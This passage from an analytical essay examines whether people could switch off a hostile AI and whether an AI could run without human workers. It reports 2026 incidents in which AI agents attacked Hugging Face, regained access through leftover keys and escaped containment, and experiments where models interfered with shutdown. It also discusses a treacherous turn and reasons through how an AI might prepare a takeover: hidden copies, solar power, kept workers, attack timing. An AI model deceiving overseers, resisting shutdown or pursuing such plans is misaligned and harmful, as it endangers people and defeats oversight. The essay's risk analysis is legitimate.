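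Finding every version of the model took longer. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. Six days later it found another version, which was getting little use, and shut that down too. OpenAI was searching its own machines and had strong reason to be thorough, so a search across thousands of companies would probably miss more.

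Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* described a failure of safeguards in a test and saw no sign that rogue agents were about to take over everything. Cotra was much more alarmed, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents were easy to shut down, which supports Engadget's view. But OpenAI stopped them a week after they had finished with Hugging Face, and a more dangerous system could do a great deal in that time.

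### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI then stopped much more than the agents. In a statement on 18 August, it said that immediately after the incident it had paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could safely resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had also paused some training, and that its largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that one large run restarted on 28 August. After another incident, on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run involved.

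The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop its own machines even when stopping is expensive. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It is less clear whether a company would stop for long if its rivals did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safeguards were good enough and that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

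The owner of an AI may wait too long to turn it off. Suppose that leaving it on carries a probability *p* of a disaster that would do damage *L*, and that turning it off costs *C*. Turning it off is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the damage would be 100 times the cost of the shutdown, people should act once the chance of disaster passes 1 per cent. But a company that would bear only a tenth of the damage has a financial reason to wait until the chance reaches 10 per cent.

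This is an argument for letting somebody outside the company order a shutdown, though an outsider would usually hear about the danger later than the company would. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, so shutdowns may be needed more often.

### Copies on other people's computers

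Yampolskiy's comparison of hostile AI with computer viruses applies to programs that have already spread. Turning off one infected computer doesn't remove the virus from the others. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines years after security companies had learned how to remove it.

WannaCry, the malicious program that disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, had a kind of off switch. Before spreading, it checked whether a certain web address existed and shut down if so. A security researcher noticed the address and registered it without knowing the effect this would have, and the main outbreak slowed within hours. A superintelligence would probably not leave such a switch in its own code.

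The comparison with viruses exaggerates how easily an AI could hide. Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte and could run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer. DeepSeek's V3 model takes up nearly 700 gigabytes, over a million times as much, and needs several expensive chips to run at a useful speed. If a superintelligence needed a whole data centre, few places could run it, and somebody would notice how much electricity it used.

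But an AI that needed only a few dozen chips could hide among the millions in use around the world. Organisations already run capable models on their own machines. In July, Hugging Face used a freely downloadable Chinese model this way to analyse the attack. A commenter under its disclosure thought four small desktop machines would be enough to run the model. A model's maker can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

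Shutting down the largest data centres would still help, because a few hidden copies would have much less computing power and could do less, and more slowly. The benefit would last only if people found those copies before they reopened the data centres, or kept the data centres closed.

### Stopping a program and undoing its work

David Linthicum, a consultant on AI and cybersecurity, says in Tom's Guide's *Bill Gates warned everyone that AI could cause a billion deaths* that a kill switch helps only if people know when to use it, can reach it, and use it before the damage is done. He then says that a kill switch "does nothing for safety". That goes too far and contradicts his first answer, since a switch used in time does help. OpenAI's shutdown came too late to protect Hugging Face, but it ended the attack on OpenAI's own network.

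Linthicum prefers limits that take effect before anyone tries to switch an AI off, such as human approval for risky actions and automatic cut-offs. He thinks it is a huge leap from the idea of an AI catastrophe to an actual one, and he worries more about incompetent people using AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain control of the internal service. Turning off the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the keys and code were still in storage. The next day OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages, and began to rebuild the whole cluster.

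Rebuilding a computer is easier than reversing what an AI has done outside it. If an AI agent orders a delivery and is then switched off, the courier will still turn up. Among attacks that might threaten everyone, how much switching off the AI would help depends greatly on the attack. Machines that hunt survivors for decades need continuing direction, so switching off the AI could save many people even late in the hunt, unless the machines could carry on by themselves. An engineered disease, the weapon that worried RAND's researchers most, would keep spreading after every computer had stopped, so switching off the AI would help least there unless people did it before the disease was released.

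### Services that people cannot do without

The Live Science essay notes that hospitals, banks, energy networks and governments depend on connected digital systems. If they also came to depend on a single AI, its owner might not dare to turn it off, even with the legal right to do so.

Switching computers off can disrupt essential services, as the WannaCry attack showed on a small scale. Britain's National Audit Office found that more than half of the English health trusts disrupted by the attack had no infected computers. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, and their staff had to use pen and paper. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though most of the world's computers were still working.

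Suppose that turning off an AI would certainly kill 100 hospital patients, and that leaving it on might kill a million people. By the earlier formula, officials should turn it off if the chance of disaster is greater than one in 10,000. Few officials would find that easy, because the deaths from the shutdown would be certain and people would blame them for it, while nobody could prove that the disaster would have happened. If officials shut the AI down for ten such alarms and all ten turned out to be false, they would have killed 1,000 people for nothing, and they might well ignore the eleventh. A hostile AI could cause false alarms to make officials ignore a real one.

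Preparation can make shutdown much less disruptive. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping independent backup systems and staff who still know how to do the work, as Ukraine's grid engineers did, and rehearsing the changeover. But a backup that ran on the same AI would not help, and companies have little reason to pay for spare staff while everything works.

The Live Science essayist expects people to act before they become so dependent. He thinks an AI-assisted version of WannaCry would cause lawsuits and business failures, and that governments would then demand a pause or force companies to spend more on safety. Cotra is less confident. She expects extremely rapid progress over the six months after the Hugging Face incident, and wrote that she was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. OpenAI's response partly fits both views, since it paused but had restarted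 a large training run by the end of August.

### An AI that waits

A superintelligence could avoid being switched off by appearing safe for as long as the switch still worked. It could do useful work and pass its tests until it had copies in too many places to shut down, or until people depended on it too heavily to turn it off, and only then act against them. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

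The incidents of 2026 can't show whether an AI would hide its intentions and wait, because if one had done so successfully, nobody would have an incident to report. Investigators could find out what OpenAI's agents had done because the agents overloaded a server and left tens of thousands of messages behind. In contrived experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but this is little evidence of how patient a far more capable system would be.

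Passing tests would not show that an AI is trustworthy if a trustworthy AI and a patient hostile one would both pass every test. Someone who started with odds of nine to one that the AI is trustworthy would have no reason to change those odds after a thousand tests. Skeptics can fairly complain that this makes the worry impossible to disprove by watching what the AI does. Other evidence could count against the worry, such as a reliable reading of the AI's aims from its internal workings.

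People may also have to rely on AI to notice the danger. According to Mother Jones, the team that investigated the July break-in depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, because people could not have read all the records in the time available. The team did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage the work, but he expects that to change with future models. Hugging Face avoided part of this problem by using another developer's model to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. That would be harder with a superintelligence, because the independent model would probably be much weaker than the one being investigated.

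Waiting would be risky for the AI too. Companies often replace their models, so an AI that waited for years might be replaced before it was ready to act, even if no one suspected it. An AI that expected this might act early, while people could still stop it, or try to pass its goals on to its successor.

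## Whether an AI could keep running without human workers

Even a hostile AI that feared being replaced might hold back from killing everyone, because people do the work that keeps its computers running. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a powerful AI could look like "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". The research group AI Impacts replies in an essay that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died suddenly in a world like today's, nobody would run the power stations or replace broken parts, and the computers the AI runs on would soon stop too.

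An AI that depended on human workers to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, even if it were hostile, could act in the physical world and had a weapon capable of doing so. RAND's researchers accepted part of this argument when they listed the ability to run without human workers among the four things an AI would need to cause extinction.

### What a data centre needs from people

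A data centre needs constant electricity. Miners, drillers and drivers supply power stations with fuel, and line crews repair cables that storms bring down. Servers turn nearly all of the electricity they use into heat, which pumps and fans must remove. Technicians replace servers that break. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in his newsletter Understanding AI in 2023 that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

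An AI could do some of the other work itself. People in a grid control room mostly read screens and give instructions, so an AI that took over their jobs might keep the grid running for a while after they died. But it could not trim the trees near power lines. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault disabled the control room's alarms, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A superintelligence would probably have noticed what the operators missed, but it would still have needed someone to cut the branches.

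Chips are the hardest part to replace. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, lasts about five to seven years. A few companies in different parts of the world handle each stage of making new ones. For example, TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML gets the mirrors for those machines from Zeiss in Germany.

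Much of the skill needed to make advanced chips is knowledge that engineers picked up on the job. AI Impacts notes that other organisations have found such expertise hard to copy. Even TSMC had trouble moving it to Arizona, where in 2023 the company delayed its first factory, blamed a shortage of skilled workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The factory eventually made advanced chips, so people can pass these skills on. But TSMC had experienced staff to teach them, and an AI that had killed the staff would have only their documents, recordings and machines.

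### An illustration with nobody in the building

Nobody has tested how long a large AI cluster would run without human workers, but published failure rates allow a rough estimate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on one of its language models, covers 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of those interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) lists failures of the GPUs (30.1 per cent) and of their memory (17.2 per cent) among the causes.

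At that rate, the cluster would have about 2,200 hardware faults a year, or 13.5 for every 100 chips. How much computing power each fault would cost depends on how much of the machine it disables. In Meta's cluster, each server held eight GPUs. If a fault disabled only one chip, the cluster would lose about 13 per cent of its chips in the first year. If every fault disabled a whole server and nobody came to fix it, the cluster would lose about 66 per cent of its servers. (With faults striking at random at a constant rate *λ* per year, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is 0.135 for a chip and 1.08 for a server.)

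Electricity would run out much sooner. A cluster of this size needs about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. Diesel generators would burn roughly 130,000 litres a day to supply that, about four road tankers' worth, and data centres usually store enough diesel for half a day to a few days.

| What fails | Rough time without staff |
|---|---|
| Servers, if the cooling stops | Minutes |
| Backup batteries, if the grid fails | Minutes |
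| Diesel generators, without deliveries | Half a day to a few days |
| Most of the power grid | Hours to weeks |
| Half the servers, if each fault disables a whole server | About 8 months |
| Half the chips, if each fault disables one chip | About 5 years |

The last two rows follow from Meta's figures. The others are rules of thumb, and the one for the grid is the least certain because it depends on the fuel and on how much of the control work an AI could take over. A hydroelectric dam might run for months without workers, but a coal-fired station needs people to keep it supplied with coal.

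The calculation for servers is probably too pessimistic, because many faults that cause interruptions disappear after a restart and leave the server usable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta cluster of about 32,000 GPUs in which seven faulty servers caused 37 interruptions. The cluster had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. But the paper puts the failure rate for 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, a higher rate per GPU than in either smaller cluster.

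Meta also reports that its staff had to step in significantly only three times during the 54 days, because software handled the rest. Software copes with a broken server by restarting the job or moving it to a healthy server, and it can't do that forever without new servers. The small number of interventions is therefore weak evidence that the cluster could nearly run itself.

### What an AI could prepare

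A commenter under the AI Impacts essay agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many. The commenter complained that the essay never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways to reduce it.

Power is the easiest need to reduce. One server with eight GPUs uses about 10 kilowatts, which solar panels covering roughly a tennis court could supply, with batteries for the night. If such a server lasted about a year on average, ten of them used one after another would last about a decade. An AI could have people install all this beforehand, and it would look like an ordinary purchase. A superintelligence might need far more than one server, but it still would not have to keep every data centre running.

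Losing power would not necessarily destroy the AI. Its files could survive on a disk for years, and it could resume work if the electricity were restored. Without people, a machine would have to restore it. A small solar-powered computer could run the AI for ten years after everyone died, but the AI might still achieve nothing if it could not repair a cable or build a replacement computer.

The chip problem may also be smaller than the list of suppliers suggests. An AI could accept slower chips, which more factories know how to make. Chip factories already use machines to carry silicon wafers between production steps, and they record enormous amounts of data about the process. A superintelligence might reconstruct much of the engineers' unwritten skill from those records, especially if it could watch them at work first.

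AI Impacts replies that the AI could not be sure of skills it had never tested. If keeping itself supplied takes 1,000 separate skills, and it is 99.9 per cent certain of each, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right at the first attempt, assuming the chances are independent. But a ruined batch of chips would not shut the AI down. It could keep trying to get each skill right until its existing computers wore out, and a stock of spare chips would give it more time.

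The AI could also test its skills while people were still alive. AI Impacts thinks that would be much easier to detect than a hidden motive, since people can see whether an AI is running a chip factory or maintaining its own power grid. But people might welcome it. A company whose AI ran a chip factory without staff would expect its costs to fall and its share price to rise, and it would probably publish the results.

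For this reason, critics of the dependence argument expect a patient AI to wait until machines have taken over the necessary work. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* calls automating the economy "the hard part" and explains that the AIs in its scenario would not want an economy that had stopped because its workers were dead. A commenter under the post pointed out that the AIs could skip automating food, films and medicine and concentrate on computers, transport, mining and weapons. That would shorten the wait, though those industries include some of the most difficult work to automate.

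### Robots in late 2026

Factories already use many robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and that 5 million were in use, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. It puts the world average at 152 robots for every 10,000 employees. Businesses also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

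Robots work best in surroundings that people have arranged for them. An industrial arm can weld the same joint thousands of times if each car arrives in the same position. A warehouse robot can carry shelves across a flat floor. Neither can go to an unfamiliar substation, find out why a breaker has jammed and free it.

Humanoid robots are meant to do more varied work, with tools and in buildings designed for people, but there are far fewer of them. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped roughly 13,000 in 2025. Some do simple work in real workplaces. Agility Robotics announced in late 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Carrying containers takes less dexterity than connecting a server's cables and cooling hoses. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, the federation thinks humanoids need human-level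 dexterity and productivity to fill gaps in the workforce.

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, shows how slow such machines can be to develop and build, even when a rich company wants them. In January 2025, Elon Musk said Tesla would build 10,000 that year. A year later he spoke of "several hundred units", according to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). He has since said that the robot contains about 10,000 unique parts and that everything about making it is new.

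Tesla started producing its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in October 2026. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026) reports that the company has not disclosed how many it has built or what they will cost. Tesla plans to make a million a year there. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026) reports that Musk expects to need "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer" to reach 20,000 a week.

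Tesla has delayed deliveries of its Optimus robot to outside customers until late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk blamed the robot's hands, durability and AI, and that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems. The first robots will mostly practise a wide range of tasks. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* explains that Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this because it has no fleet of working robots to learn from, as it does with its cars.

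A superintelligence could remove some of these delays more easily than others. If the main problem is programming a robot to thread a cable through a rack, a much better programmer might solve it quickly. But better software would not stop a robot's finger joint from wearing out after a few months of hard use. Engineers would have to design a better joint, test it and change the production line.

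Driving has changed more since 2023 than anything else on Lee's list. Tesla launched a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals in Austin in 2026. A driverless tanker could in principle bring diesel to a data centre, but a person or a machine would still have to connect the hose.

### How fast a robot workforce could grow

Soares's fear of robots that build factories and more robots does not depend on today's production figures. Once robots can do every job involved in making robots, how fast new ones are built can depend on how many already exist. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek think that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise economic growth. They add that automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself. The second point supports the skeptics' view that an AI in a data centre, however brilliant,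 still needs an industrial economy.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that economic output could double roughly every year if AI and robots did all the work. His calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another. For instance, making steel takes machines and electricity, and making machines takes steel. He combines the tables with figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it put all its output into expanding and none into luxuries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows for changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and reaches a central estimate of four to eight months for each doubling.

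How quickly the number of robots doubles matters a great deal. A hypothetical 20,000 robots able to do all the necessary work today would become 320,000 after four years if their number doubled every year, but about 82 million if it doubled every four months. For comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots, growing at 9 per cent a year, takes about eight years to double.

Binder's figures are for the fastest growth that production methods would allow, and he accepts that the existing economy could not immediately grow that fast because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. With current technology, energy production would be the tightest bottleneck, which would make it harder for an AI to run more computers.

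A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* still expected fast growth, but suspected that advanced chips would be a bigger obstacle because doubling their production every year could be difficult with existing technology. Someone who shared an episode of a podcast by the research organisation Forethought, in which Binder discussed his work, wrote that he had shown an industrial explosion was possible, but that his analyses "say very little about its likelihood".

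That criticism is fair, and there is another problem with using his work to predict when an attack would come. His calculation starts after robots have replaced human labour, and no robots can yet do that across a whole industry. It can help estimate how long an AI would need once it had a few thousand machines as capable as human workers, but not when it will get them.

Lee doubts that an AI could build such a workforce in secret. In a reply to readers, he imagined an AI that had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers and was trying to build an army of robots. He argued that local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for, and that workers would get suspicious and some would report it. The AI could move the work to a remote island or split it among small workshops around the world, but the island might have no port or airport,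 and the workshops could not make the heaviest weapons. He concluded that people would notice and stop the project long before it became a global threat.

This argument is persuasive about a secret project, but the AI in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* does not need secrecy. Tesla already has a factory, a chief executive and permission to build robots. An AI that helped such a company solve its problem with designing robot hands would get a robot workforce with the shareholders' approval.

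Some of Lee's readers discussed whether people should deliberately keep AI dependent on human workers. One proposed banning robots with enough dexterity to maintain computers and power lines. Another preferred to allow such robots only under an on-site operator, who might control up to ten. The first reader replied that inspectors could easily see whether a robot had skilful hands, but not whether it had a hidden wireless connection. Either rule would have to apply worldwide. A third reader warned that keeping people in control of the physical world would mean giving up enormous gains in productivity. For now, good robot hands are hard to make, which provides much of the protection that a ban would, but companies are spending billions to solve that problem.

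### Keeping some people as workers

An AI that could not yet replace people might kill most of them and keep the ones it needed. Chip production alone would require many workers. TSMC, which makes chips, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, together employ well over 100,000 people and rely on thousands of suppliers. The AI would also need miners, power-line crews and drivers, along with farmers, doctors and others to keep the workers alive. For illustration, an AI that kept 10 million people would have killed more than 99.8 per cent of humanity without causing extinction.

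AI Impacts objects that the AI would need all the workers it depended on to cooperate, which is much harder than persuading a small group it had chosen. These workers live in different countries and have different loyalties. Many would have just lost their families, and an engineer who wanted revenge could ruin a chip factory alone.

Forced labor has sustained a war economy before, which weakens the skeptic's case. By 1944, Germany was using more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them against their will, and it kept producing aircraft and tanks. Some of these workers sabotaged what they made, but not enough to stop production. However, the German state had human guards and police, and an AI would need people or machines to do that work.

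The AI would also have difficulty choosing who survived. A disease or a collapse of the food supply would affect electricians and engineers along with everyone else. To protect millions of selected workers, the AI would have to make visible preparations before it attacked, or use a weapon that let it choose its victims.

Taking control while leaving nearly everyone at work would be much simpler for an AI than doing without human workers. People might keep the power stations running, as they do now, because they were paid and needed the electricity themselves. Many might not know that they were working for a hostile AI. Skeptics cannot cite the AI's need for human labour as an argument against this kind of takeover, because it would still have all the workers it needed.

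Two commenters under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* disagreed about how long human workers would be safe from a hostile AI. The first expected it to keep some people for experiments or for work in places such as radioactive mines. The second replied that purpose-built machines tolerate radiation far better than people do. This commenter argued that people are useful because they are a workforce that already exists, and that robots could replace them once the robots had good enough software and were cheap enough.

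### An AI that does not mind dying with us

Some AIs might attack even if it meant their own end. AI Impacts concedes that its argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, which the AI could not pursue after its computers stopped. But AI Impacts points out that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to gather resources and get rid of the people in its way. The goals usually used to explain why an AI would turn on humanity therefore also give it a reason to keep its computers running.

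An AI that needed human workers to keep running would usually have a reason not to kill them. But it might have a goal that didn't require its own survival, such as ending all human suffering, and might think it could achieve that by killing everyone. A person who wanted everyone dead might also give an AI that goal. AI Impacts acknowledges that murder-suicide happens among humans and considers it a real but lesser danger.

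An AI that did not care about its own survival might still fail to kill everyone in its first attack. Machines might then have to hunt the survivors for decades, and the AI could not direct them if its power failed after a week. Its indifference would make a terrible attack more likely, but it would not make extinction much easier unless the AI had prepared its own power and repairs or had a weapon that could reach everyone without further direction.

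An AI could also destroy itself by mistake. A commenter under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* thought people paid too little attention to the possibility that an AI might miscalculate. The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents tended to reason towards whatever interpretation let them continue their task. An AI with the same habit might convince itself that its robots were ready when they were not. Its dependence on people would not protect them if the AI failed to recognise it.

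### How long the dependence lasts

Even an AI that wanted to survive and judged its position correctly might attack before it was ready, if waiting was also dangerous. If it needs *T* more years to become self-sufficient, and each year people or a rival AI have a probability *h* of discovering or replacing it, its chance of lasting until it is ready is (1 − *h*)^*T*. With *h* at 10 per cent and *T* at ten years, that is about 35 per cent. An AI that cared only about survival would then do better to attack now only if it had more than a 35 per cent chance of managing without people. With *h* at 30 per cent, the chance of lasting ten years falls to about 3 per cent, and attacking now could look attractive even if the AI had only a slim chance of managing without people.

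An AI with no capable robots would have almost no chance of managing without people, so it would do better to wait, bargain or seek control while keeping its workforce alive. The lack of such robots is the strongest evidence in the skeptics' favour in late 2026. An AI that killed everyone this year would have 5 million industrial robots, most of them fixed in place, and well over 10,000 humanoids that still have trouble using their hands.

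Dependence on human workers therefore delays an attack by an AI that wants to survive, but does not rule one out. Munkittrick himself accepted this limit in Discover, where he saw no need to worry until robots did all the work. The length of the delay depends less on the number of robots than on when a group of them can maintain a power line, a data centre and a chip factory, and then build their own replacements, for a few years without human help.
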